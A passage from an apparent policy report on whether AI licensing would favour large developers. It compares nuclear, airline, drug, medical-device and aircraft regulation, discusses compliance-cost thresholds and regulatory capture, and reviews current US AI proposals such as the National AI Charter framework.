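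TerraPower got its permit under the 70-year-old Part 50, which also weakens the argument that new designs had to wait for Part 53. It used a risk-based method that the NRC had endorsed as guidance in 2020, well before the agency finished writing the new rule. But the Department of Energy had chosen TerraPower and one other developer for a programme in which the department planned to invest $3.2 billion. A company without such support might not have lasted through the years of preparation.

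### The Energy Department's separate route

Developers of test reactors can initially avoid NRC licensing. In May 2025 Trump also signed Executive Order 14301, which directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of having them reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies. The companies would pay their own costs and operate under the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence.

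Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five stages of approval: a partnership agreement, an agreement on nuclear safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and an inspection of the company's readiness to start.

Four reactors started by the target date: Antares Nuclear's on 4 June, Valar Atomics' on 18 June, Deployable Energy's on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' shortly after midnight on 4 July. The department presents them as proof that regulatory reform can speed up innovation. They are good evidence that small companies can build test reactors quickly when approval comes quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether commercial versions would be safe.

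The Department of Energy (2026) acknowledged that Aalo's test was a "zero-power" test. Engineers describe a chain reaction by a number *k*, the ratio of fissions in one generation to those in the generation before. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and continues at a steady rate when *k* is exactly 1. That rate can be so low that the reactor produces almost no heat. Aalo's engineers added fuel in steps and compared the neutron readings with their predictions until *k* reached 1. They can also use the reactor to measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction and how reliably the rods can stop it.

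These measurements are useful, but many of the serious hazards come from heat. A reactor that has run at full power for a long time still produces about 6% to 7% of that power just after shutdown, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. For the 30-megawatt reactor Aalo plans next, that would be about two megawatts, which the coolant would have to remove. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, this leftover heat melted the fuel. A zero-power reactor builds up too little radioactive material to test protection against such an accident.

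Aalo is testing its sodium system separately and has yet to run sodium through a fuelled core. According to POWER (2026), Aalo plans to demonstrate safety mechanisms in 2028, and its wider programme includes tests of sudden load changes, pump failures and long runs at full power. Antares has dismantled its first reactor to make way for one it intends to run for six months in 2027. These planned tests will be much better evidence for a commercial licence.

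### Reusing the test results, and the objections

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use safety analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the military. The president's order had told the agency to look only at new risks and not revisit those the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious because applicants must explain how the earlier work meets the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards.

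FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes the main objections to the rule. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that it would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the evidence could be classified. Others pointed out that military and civilian reactors may have different standards for acceptable risk and containment. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that the rule did not change what applicants had to prove, and it added a clause to confirm this.

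The clause answers the legal objection, but the agency may no longer have enough experienced people to check what another department has already approved. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that it had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget. A reviewer with little time or experience will be tempted to accept the earlier analysis, whatever the rule allows.

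Deadlines add to that temptation. Nieh says the NRC will take more than 18 months when a safety review needs it, and that it "will not issue a decision if it's not safe". The Kemmerer case partly supports him, because the commission let its end-of-year target pass. But the evidence on drugs approved just before a deadline is a reason to watch how NRC staff handle difficult applications as the 18-month limit approaches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, which Nieh denies.

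### Writing AI rules that can change

An AI licensing law could entrench current designs in much the same way. For example, it might require developers to finish training a model, freeze it and submit that version for testing. A company that releases a new model every few months could do this easily, but the maker of a system that keeps learning from its users would never have a final version to submit. That developer would need an exemption even if its system were safer.

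Part 53 reduces this problem by defining the safety result and leaving the applicant to show how its design achieves it. Without an equivalent of the nuclear risk assessment, an AI regulator would probably have to start with a fixed list of tests and safeguards. Such a list is easier to enforce but more likely to become outdated.

Outdated rules would do more damage in AI because the technology changes faster. The NRC's first listed public meeting on Part 53 was in September 2020, a few months after OpenAI announced its GPT-3 language model, and the rule took effect in April 2026. An AI rule designed around GPT-3 and completed on the same timetable would have been several generations of models out of date when it took effect.

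A legislature could put the safety goal in the statute and leave the tests to guidance, which a regulator can revise more quickly. TerraPower's use of the 2020 guidance suggests this can work. However, officials with more freedom to choose tests and grant exemptions can more easily favour a friendly company, which critics of AI licensing fear. The law could limit that risk by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for every exemption and offer the same terms to any later applicant in the same position.

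## Safety certificates and permission to compete in US aviation

Between 1938 and 1984, an American airline that carried passengers between states needed both safety certificates and an economic entry licence. The safety certificates covered its aircraft, crews and maintenance. The economic licence covered its routes and gave it permission to compete. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) issued economic licences on grounds such as public need rather than safety, so it could turn away an airline whose safety nobody questioned. Critics who expect licensing to protect large firms can find strong evidence in the board's record, but that evidence concerns permission to compete, not safety certificates.

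### How the board used its powers

The law required the board to judge whether a new service met the "public convenience and necessity". *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how this worked. An airline needed the board's authority to serve each city and to fly directly between any two of them, so the board decided how many airlines competed on each route. The board also had to approve fares, which were generally about the same for all airlines on a route.

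Bailey, an economist who served on the board in its last years, reports in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the board admitted no new trunk carriers, the large airlines on the main long-distance routes, from 1938 to 1976. Over roughly the same period, travel on regulated airlines grew about 230-fold, while mergers cut the number of trunk carriers from 16 to 11. The board did license smaller local airlines after the Second World War, but mainly to provide subsidised flights to smaller communities.

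The board could block an applicant without ruling on its case. Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) gives the example of World Airways, a charter company that applied in 1966 to fly across the country for $79. The board gave the application a low priority, then dismissed it under a rule that treated cases unheard after three years as moot. Levine, a lawyer at the board around that time, calculated with a colleague that World would have earned 30% to 40% on its investment. The regular fare when he wrote was $174. In the early 1970s, the board refused for almost six years to hear any application to change the routes an airline could fly, according to *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* by Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the board and helped to dismantle it.

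Federal Express, then a new parcel airline, had no full licence from the Civil Aeronautics Board, so it could operate only small aircraft. In 1975 it asked to use five larger ones. The board refused, so Federal Express flew several small jets together on busy routes, with no gain in safety.

Passengers lost far more from the exclusion of rivals than the incumbents' shareholders gained. Kahn puts the trunk carriers' average return on equity in the early 1970s at only 3%. The carriers could not win passengers by cutting fares, so they competed with extra flights, newer aircraft and better meals until their costs had risen to match the fares. Planes flew little more than half full. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, adds that airline employees could win higher wages because no cheaper rival could enter.

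### Airlines that flew within one state

The FAA certified every airline's aircraft, pilots and mechanics, but the board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas therefore had to meet federal safety rules but did not need the board's permission to compete. They provided a natural experiment in how much the economic licence added to fares.

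Levine had pointed out the difference in a 1965 *Yale Law Journal* article. Later figures from his 1976 article and from Bailey show a similar gap.

| Date | Fare within one state | Fare set by the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles to San Francisco, about 340 miles: $11.43 by turboprop, $13.50 by jet | Boston to Washington, about 400 miles: $24.65 |
| 1974 | Los Angeles to San Francisco: $18.75 | Boston to Washington: $41.67 |
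| January 1976 | Los Angeles to San Francisco: $22.50 | Same journey, on a ticket bought outside California: $44 |
| January 1976 | Dallas to San Antonio: $25, or $15 at nights and weekends | Same journey: $37 |

The 1976 comparisons are the most persuasive because each uses a single route, so weather and distance don't differ. In 1975, Edward Kennedy's Senate hearings examined whether Boston to Washington was more expensive to serve. The two routes had similar traffic, and the FAA found no extra cost from weather. The airlines' trade association could explain only about $6 of a difference that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

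Much of the saving came from carrying more people on each aircraft. Pacific Southwest fitted 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60% of them, or about 95 passengers. American Airlines fitted 121 seats in the same model and filled 55%, or about 67 passengers. If both flights cost the same to operate, Pacific Southwest would spend about 30% less per passenger.

In *Airline Regulation in America* (1970), William Jordan compared California's airlines with the regulated ones. He concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32% to 47% lower without the board, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973), which adds that he relied on a rather limited set of routes. His range means that actual fares were 47% to 89% higher than they would have been without the board. GAO used a cost model covering many more routes and estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22% to 52% too high, costing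 passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO's estimate is probably the better guide to the country as a whole, although it also depends on assumptions about how full the planes would have been.

California's airlines faced some economic regulation. A state commission oversaw their fares and, from September 1965, also controlled entry to the market. New airlines also struggled to compete. Six started flying within California between 1962 and 1964, and all had stopped by February 1965. Pacific Southwest was the most successful survivor, so its costs were probably lower than a typical new airline could have achieved.

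The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because one airline does not fly enough for its fatal accidents to be a reliable measure of its safety. Pacific Southwest had no fatal accident until September 1978, when one of its jets collided with a light aircraft over San Diego and 144 people died.

### Ending one permission and keeping the other

The CAB originally wrote safety rules and awarded routes. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved safety rulemaking to what is now the FAA and left the board in charge of routes and fares. When Congress later decided that economic licensing had failed, it could abolish the board without disturbing the safety certificates.

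Congress deregulated air cargo in 1977 and passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over market entry by the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA continued to regulate safety.

Few people had expected this reform. Levine predicted in 1976 that fundamental reform was unlikely because airlines, aircraft makers, regulators and members of Congress all benefited from the existing system. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), he treated the outcome as a problem for theories that regulation exists to serve the regulated industry, because they did not predict that Congress would take the benefit away. The US political system took 40 years to correct the mistake.

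Fares fell a long way after 1978, partly because of deregulation and partly because aircraft became more efficient. In 1978 prices, the average fare fell from 10.08 cents a mile in 1970 to 4.20 cents in 2006. Bailey cites an estimate by the economists Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose that fares in 2005 were about 30% below what the board's formula would have produced. Applied to the 2006 figure, that implies a regulated fare of about 6 cents, so deregulation would account for roughly a third of the fall. The 30% saving was worth about $28 billion to passengers in a single year. Borenstein and Rose's estimate assumes that the board would have kept its old formula.

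New airlines entered quickly, and many of them failed. People Express began flying in 1981 and had merged into a larger airline by 1987. Southwest, now free to fly outside Texas, grew into one of the country's four largest airlines. Several old trunk carriers, including Pan American and Eastern, went out of business.

### Accidents after 1978

One fear was that airlines under pressure to cut fares would also cut maintenance and training. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Competition could therefore plausibly reduce safety by lowering profits. But airlines had also earned poor profits under the board's protection, so her result does not show that ending protection caused more accidents. Earlier studies, which GAO cited in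 1977, had found no link between profits and fatality rates.

Fatal accidents per flight continued to fall after deregulation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. This record rules out a large, lasting decline in safety, but it does not show that deregulation was harmless. The rate was already falling before 1978, and it might have fallen faster if the board had remained. Airlines were also installing devices that warned pilots of high ground and nearby aircraft, and crews were learning to handle sudden changes of wind. In 1981 the government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, which makes the early years of deregulation especially hard to interpret.

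The small number of fatal accidents makes any effect of deregulation on safety even harder to detect. If airlines would have had four fatal accidents a year under the old system and deregulation raised the rate by a quarter, they would have 40 over eight years instead of 32. Chance alone would often move the total by five or six, so even this substantial increase would be easy to miss.

Overall accident figures for the large airlines also leave out some of the flights that changed most. After 1978 those airlines handed many small-town routes to commuter airlines, whose smaller aircraft came under looser safety rules and had worse accident records. The FAA did not apply the large-airline rules to commuter aircraft with ten or more seats until the 1990s. But lower fares also drew some travellers out of their cars, which are much more dangerous than airliners. Congress seems to have removed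 the economic licence without causing a visible rise in airline accidents, and the safety certificates still in force probably helped.

### The remaining entry test and later mergers

A new airline still needs both the FAA's approval and a finding by the Department of Transportation that it is fit. The department checks its managers' competence, its finances and its record of obeying the law. Much of this test relates to safety, because an airline without enough money might neglect maintenance.

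The department also requires American ownership and control, a rule with no such direct connection to safety. After established airlines objected to Virgin America's application, the department tentatively refused in December 2006 to let it fly because Britain's Virgin Group appeared to control it. The company changed its ownership and management, won approval and started flying in August 2007. The rule gave incumbents a way to delay a rival without raising any doubt about its aircraft, though for months rather than decades.

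Abolishing the economic licence did not guarantee a market with many airlines. Levine had predicted few airlines on each route but many more in the industry as a whole, and the second prediction proved wrong in the long run. Between 2008 and 2013, Delta merged with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran, and American with US Airways. In 2024, American, Delta, Southwest and United each had roughly 16% to 18% of domestic passenger traffic, and together they had a little over two-thirds.

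These mergers did not depend on a board that controlled entry. Large airlines had loyalty schemes and networks built around hub airports, and they held many of the gates and landing slots that a newcomer would need. Antitrust officials also allowed the mergers, usually in return for concessions. Concentration in an industry with safety licensing therefore does not prove that the licensing caused it.

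### Sorting the AI proposals

The aviation precedent suggests checking whether an AI licence would let an official refuse a developer whose model had passed every safety test. A licence limited to safety would not. If officials can also consider market need, ownership or public benefit, the licence gives them some of the power that the CAB had.

Many current proposals would not create a power to decide who may compete. President Trump's June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary review. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, would place binding duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that threshold would not determine who may compete (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to licensing because independent auditors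 would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

| Proposal | Role before release | Possible grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary review | None |
| House discussion draft | Duties on large developers | Not a licensing proposal |
| Cantwell framework | Audit against federal standards | Failure to meet safety standards |
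| Hinton's test of more good than harm | Approval by an independent authority | Danger, or too little benefit |
| National AI Charter | Company charter and, for high-risk systems, approval of the system | Danger, ownership, other business lines, board membership or labour relations |

Hinton's proposal is hard to classify. He wants to prevent harm, but an authority that weighs all of a model's benefits could refuse a safe model because it judged those benefits too small. It might also count lost jobs as a harm and protect existing businesses from competition.

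### The National AI Charter framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released the National AI Charter framework on 1 October 2026, an outline for a bill that models the licensing of AI companies on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller ones. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

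The safety conditions would require high-risk systems to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive approval before release. Companies would need an independent chief safety officer, and their executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

Other conditions cover ownership and governance. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked on 1 December, said Amazon Web Services would have to divest one of the two. Chartered companies could not run search engines or social networks, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Their boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and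 a technical safety specialist, and companies would have to bargain with their workers' unions.

Jayapal's supporters regard market structure as a public concern in itself. In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Jayapal argues that a few large technology companies built their dominance on surveillance and that AI companies are following the same course. A company that owns the computing centres its rivals rent can charge them more or favour its own models, and safety tests of the models would not detect this. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, describes those companies as unaccountable monopolies. On this view, the government's job is much harder once a company has become dominant.

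Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must meet public terms before they do business. The comparison is partly right. From 1970 to 2005, the law required a competition review of new reactor applications, and regulators sometimes made utilities open their power lines to smaller rivals as a condition of a licence. But the FDA cannot refuse a safe and effective drug on the grounds that its maker is too large.

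The CAB's record is only a partial argument against the charter. The board protected incumbents, whereas Jayapal wants to break some up. Economists had also found no sign that an airline needed to be large to be efficient, so there was little reason to limit entry. Training a frontier model, however, costs so much that only a few companies may be able to do it even without limits on entry. Supporters of the charter could add that the airline mergers show that a market can become concentrated after entry licensing ends.

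The charter would still let politicians refuse a company for reasons unrelated to danger. A start-up would need a vote in Congress once its value reached $1 billion, perhaps as it was becoming a serious rival to larger companies with more lobbyists. New York's legislature similarly once granted bank charters one at a time, often as political favours, until an 1838 law opened banking to anyone who met general conditions. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

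Congress could pursue the same aims through separate laws. One agency could test high-risk models and refuse approval only on safety grounds, while a general law, enforced by the courts, could limit what AI companies may own. Jayapal proposed an ownership limit in 2021 with the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. A House committee approved the bill, but it never became law. A charter would also have to pass Congress, though supporters may see the bill's failure as a reason to try one.

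## Whether compliance costs favour large firms

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out by refusing them permission to compete. A safety regulator could have the same effect without refusing anyone, if small companies cannot afford to meet its requirements.

### A fixed cost and a size threshold

A fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of a company's revenue as the company grows. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, documents and compliance staff. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. If both would otherwise keep 20% of their revenue as profit, the law takes 1% of the larger developer's profit and all of the smaller one's. The smaller developer may then close or sell itself to the larger one. A large firm can therefore gain from the law, despite the expense, if the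 law drives its rivals out of business.

A legislature could exempt small firms, for example by applying the duty only to firms with at least $500 million in revenue. The smaller developer then keeps its $20 million profit. But a developer just below the threshold makes almost $100 million in profit, which falls to $80 million once it crosses the threshold. Its revenue has to exceed $600 million before it is better off than it was just below the threshold.

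A fast-growing company has little reason to hold its revenue below a regulatory threshold. One that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $600 million in about three months, while one growing by 5% a year takes almost four years. French labour law adds duties at 50 employees, and there are clearly more firms than expected just below that size.

A fee that starts at zero at the threshold and rises gradually would remove the jump. Safety tests are harder to phase in because a partial test may be useless. The government could, however, pay part of the testing costs for smaller firms. A revenue threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. A capability threshold, which applies stricter duties at a given level of dangerous ability, would cover that company but also make it pay the full $20 million.

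### Drug companies and the cost of approval

The drug industry provides good evidence for the critics' argument. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, grouped American drug companies by how much they spent on research and, like Grabowski and colleagues, used British productivity trends to isolate the effect of FDA regulation. The smaller companies suffered devastating losses of research productivity. The largest had only moderate losses and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to offset them. This overall gain is less certain than the smaller companies' losses, because it depends on estimating what the large companies would have sold against rival drugs that never appeared.

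Estimates of what it costs to develop a new drug today differ mainly in what they include. The narrowest include only the money spent on the drug that succeeded. Others add the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At a return of 8.1% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $218 million.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) shows how much each addition matters. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) draws on the published accounts of 268 companies and the trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019. The best-known figure, $2.6 billion, comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, and Scientific American's *Cost to Develop New Pharmaceutical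 Drug Now Exceeds $2.5B* gives its two parts.

| Estimate | Successful drug only | With failures | With failures and investors' forgone returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | $150 million | Not given | $708 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | $369 million | Not given | $1.31 billion |
| Tufts, mean | Not given | $1.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

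Mulcahy and colleagues object that some estimates rest on confidential company figures that outsiders cannot check. They also prefer the median because a few very expensive drugs distort the mean. Leaving out two of their 38 drugs lowers the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million. All of these totals include some trials that a careful company would run even without licensing, so they do not measure the cost of licensing alone.

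The difference in costs between large and small companies matters more for competition than the total cost. Mulcahy and colleagues divided each company's research spending by its patient-months, the number of patients in its trials multiplied by the months they took part. An additional patient-month was associated with $6,176 of spending at the 20 largest companies and $8,501 at the others. At those rates, a trial that follows 1,000 patients for a year would be associated with about $74 million of spending at a large company and $102 million at a smaller one. Some of the gap may exist because large and small companies do different kinds of research.

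The FDA partly compensates companies with fewer than 500 employees by waiving the fee for their first application. In fiscal year 2026, that fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, so the waiver would cover only about a sixth of the $28 million difference in the example and less than 1% of the median cost of a new drug.

### Why small companies still develop new drugs

Thierer and Chilson returned to the subject after Hassett's remark about an "FDA drug", writing in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that the drug approval process "is endured primarily by large companies". Recent figures on which companies win approval are more mixed.

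Many small companies take their drugs through approval themselves. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* attributes almost two-thirds of the FDA's 2024 approvals to biotechnology companies, up from less than half in 2023. Van Arnum's *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* credits small and medium-sized companies with about 75% of the small-molecule drugs approved in 2025, the chemically made kind that includes most pills. But large companies hold 56% of the FDA's approvals for rare-disease drugs and small ones 30%, according to *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*. These counts define "small" differently. Small companies also often sell or license promising drugs to large ones before the expensive late trials, so some drugs credited to large companies began in small ones.

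Small companies can bear costs of this size because the relevant *R* is the drug's expected revenue, not the company's current revenue. A drug likely to earn $1 billion a year can justify a $708 million investment whoever owns it. A company with no sales can raise the money from investors or a larger partner and hire a contract research organisation to run the trials. This works only if investors believe in the drug, and they will usually charge an untested company more for funding than an established one.

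Approval can also help an unknown company by certifying its product. Suppose a drug is worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If buyers think a famous company's unproven drug has a 90% chance of working and an unknown company's has a 50% chance, they will pay up to $90 for the famous company's drug and $50 for the unknown company's. If approval raises both chances to 95%, they will pay up to $95 for either. The unknown company can then charge up to $45 more per sale, compared with $5 more for the famous one, and the extra revenue may repay the cost of the trials.

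Grennan and Town (2015) found evidence of this kind of learning in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compares medical devices in Europe and the United States. Stricter American testing reduced buyers' uncertainty but delayed products and raised the cost of entry. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Approval also matters to investors. *Why Learning How to Chase Butterflies Matters*, about clinicians who start device companies, describes how a venture becomes worth more once regulators let it sell its product.

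This evidence does not refute Thomas, because new biology, venture capital and contract research have all helped small companies since 1990, and those companies might have an even larger share without the rules. But Congress kept the efficacy requirement throughout this period, so the requirement evidently did not protect the large companies' position permanently.

An AI start-up would probably benefit less from certification, because most customers can judge a model's usefulness for themselves. A safety licence would matter more to customers such as banks and hospitals, which may hesitate to trust an unknown supplier and cannot easily test for hidden dangers themselves.

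### Medical devices under heavier and lighter rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need approval backed by clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the maker of a Class I device mostly just has to register its factory. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which the average cost of getting through the process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

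Being the first to seek approval for a new kind of product is also expensive. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Stern, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. By a rough calculation, the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if they find it harder to pay for the wait.

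Technical novelty explained little of the delay, but reviews became noticeably shorter when the FDA had published objective guidelines. An AI regulator could therefore help small developers by publishing its tests early. In AI, the extra delay might instead fall on the largest developers, because one of them usually builds the first model to reach a new level of ability. That developer would face the slowest review, and smaller rivals would learn from it what the regulator wanted.

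Rogers compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it had left alone. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies making their first device submission rose by 600%, but from a low base, going from about one per decade for each type of device to about seven.

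Lighter rules helped the least experienced companies most. Those that had spent the least time in FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Established companies still brought out most of the additional devices. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier draft, put the new entrants' share at roughly 30%.

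Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, but the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. This estimate covers only 15 types of device, which Rogers matched to procedures with a language model. When he used matches made by human experts, his estimate was a fall of about 13%.

Serious injuries fell after the moves to Class I and did not rise consistently after the moves to Class II, although there were signs of more hospitalisations after the latter. Rogers argues that makers of Class I devices took more care because they lost a legal defence based on complying with FDA rules, which made them easier to sue. The improvement was weaker among small companies, which can go bankrupt instead of paying for all the harm they cause. Liability therefore weighs less on small companies than on large ones, the opposite of a fixed compliance cost. Rogers suggests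 requiring small companies to carry insurance, but the premiums would be another cost that large companies might bear more easily.

The device results are a better guide to when an AI regulator should relax its rules than to whether it should have any. Rogers's main analysis includes only 12 moves from Class III to Class II, and the FDA had picked devices whose risks it thought it understood. He estimates that such a move makes injuries more severe unless the type of device is at least about 30 years old, and a new frontier model has no comparable record.

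### Why so few companies build large airliners

The cost of developing and building large airliners would favour large companies even without certification. Aircraft manufacturing is therefore a weaker case for the critics than it looks, although every large airliner needs a type certificate and Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of them. If a manufacturer spends $15 billion on a new airliner and makes $15 million on each one, it must sell 1,000 to recover its money, before interest. If certification accounted for a tenth of the $15 billion and the government abolished it, the company would still have to sell 900. The true share is hard to establish, because manufacturers would do much of the testing anyway.

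Experience gives established manufacturers another advantage. By an old industry rule of thumb, the labour needed to build an aircraft falls by about 20% each time the total number built doubles. A newcomer building its hundredth aircraft would then need about twice as much labour as a rival building its thousandth.

The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier got its C Series airliner certified but still could not stay in the market. It spent about $6 billion on the aircraft, against a planned $3.4 billion, and won FAA approval in 2016. The next year it agreed to give Airbus control of the programme for no cash. By then Boeing, an incumbent, had used trade law to ask the American government for import duties on the aircraft, and safety rules played no part in that dispute.

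Certification did more damage to Mitsubishi, which cancelled its SpaceJet regional airliner in 2023. After 15 years, the company still had no type certificate and had repeatedly redesigned the aircraft to meet rules it had little experience with. China's C919, a rival to the most popular Boeing and Airbus models, entered service at home in 2023 without American or European approval. In 2025 the head of the EU's aviation agency expected the agency's review to take another three to six years. Certification is therefore an obstacle to newcomers, as it should be if their aircraft are not yet safe enough.

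Larger business jets have to meet the same FAA design rules as airliners, but they cost far less to develop than a large airliner. Gulfstream, Bombardier, Dassault, Textron and Embraer all make them. Since five companies can compete under the same certification rules, most of the concentration in large airliners probably comes from development cost and scale.

The rules are lighter for small aircraft. Since 2004, companies have been able to sell light-sport aircraft, originally simple machines with no more than two seats, without a type certificate if they declare that the aircraft meet standards written by an industry body. Companies introduced more than a hundred models within about a decade, which suggests that lighter rules encourage entry, although two-seaters are also cheap to design. Even full certification did not keep out Cirrus, which began by selling aircraft kits. It obtained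 a type certificate for a four-seater in 1998 and went on to outsell its older rivals.

### Who would pay in AI

In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Thierer and Chilson argue that big firms can hire lawyers and lobbyists and survive a delayed release, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Advocates of licensing answer that it would cover only the largest developers. Several current proposals set such limits, including the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that reserves its heaviest duties for very large companies.

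The advocates have a good answer on direct costs. A university laboratory below the threshold would pay nothing. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, $20 million is only 2% of the training cost, and a company that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $20 million.

Delay is a more serious problem for newcomers. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month and has no model on sale. A three-month review would cost it $150 million before it earned anything, while an established developer could pay its staff from sales of its existing models. By the time the start-up had a frontier model, it might also have outgrown any exemption for small developers.

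A threshold can also catch smaller companies as technology improves. If a law covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years. The legislature would have to raise the threshold regularly to cover only large developers, but a model that is cheap to train can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

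If the critics are right, fewer new companies should reach the frontier after a licensing law passes than before it, or than in countries without such a law, and some developers should stay just below the threshold. If the advocates are right, exempt companies should keep growing past the threshold at the same rate, and those just above it should spend only a few per cent of their budgets on compliance. Since January 2026, California has applied its strictest frontier AI duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so researchers can begin to check whether companies there are staying just below that level. However, they will have few companies to study, and California's law mainly requires disclosure, which costs much less than waiting for approval.

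Developers have little reason to publish the records that would provide better evidence. A licensing law could require the regulator to report each applicant's size, what it spent on the application and how long the review took, including for abandoned applications. Without those, the record would leave out the companies most likely to have found the process too expensive.

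## Who does the checking, and how regulators are captured

Compliance costs can favour large firms even when the regulator is honest. Many critics of licensing also expect the regulator to end up serving the firms it is supposed to check, which would be worse. Whether this happens depends heavily on who does the checking, because agencies rarely do all of it themselves.

### The routes to capture

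The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $1 a year and passes the money to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year, enough to pay for a team of lobbyists, but no consumer has much reason to fight over $1. Stigler thought industries especially wanted limits on new competitors, which the Civil Aeronautics Board gave the established airlines for 40 years.

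Companies can lobby over the rules, and they can also influence the officials who apply them. An agency that cannot test a product itself needs the company's data, and often the company's engineers to explain it. Even without bribery, the agency's staff may gradually come to see risks as those engineers do.

Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps to show their skill. Whether career moves weaken enforcement seems to depend on what the next employer wants.

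Regulators may also be captured through fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies' fees pay for the FDA's faster reviews. A company that dislikes the FDA's answer cannot take its application and fee to a rival agency, so this arrangement is safer than letting a company choose and pay its own checker. But the industry can still bargain as a group, because the FDA negotiates its review targets with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years.

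### Proving capture
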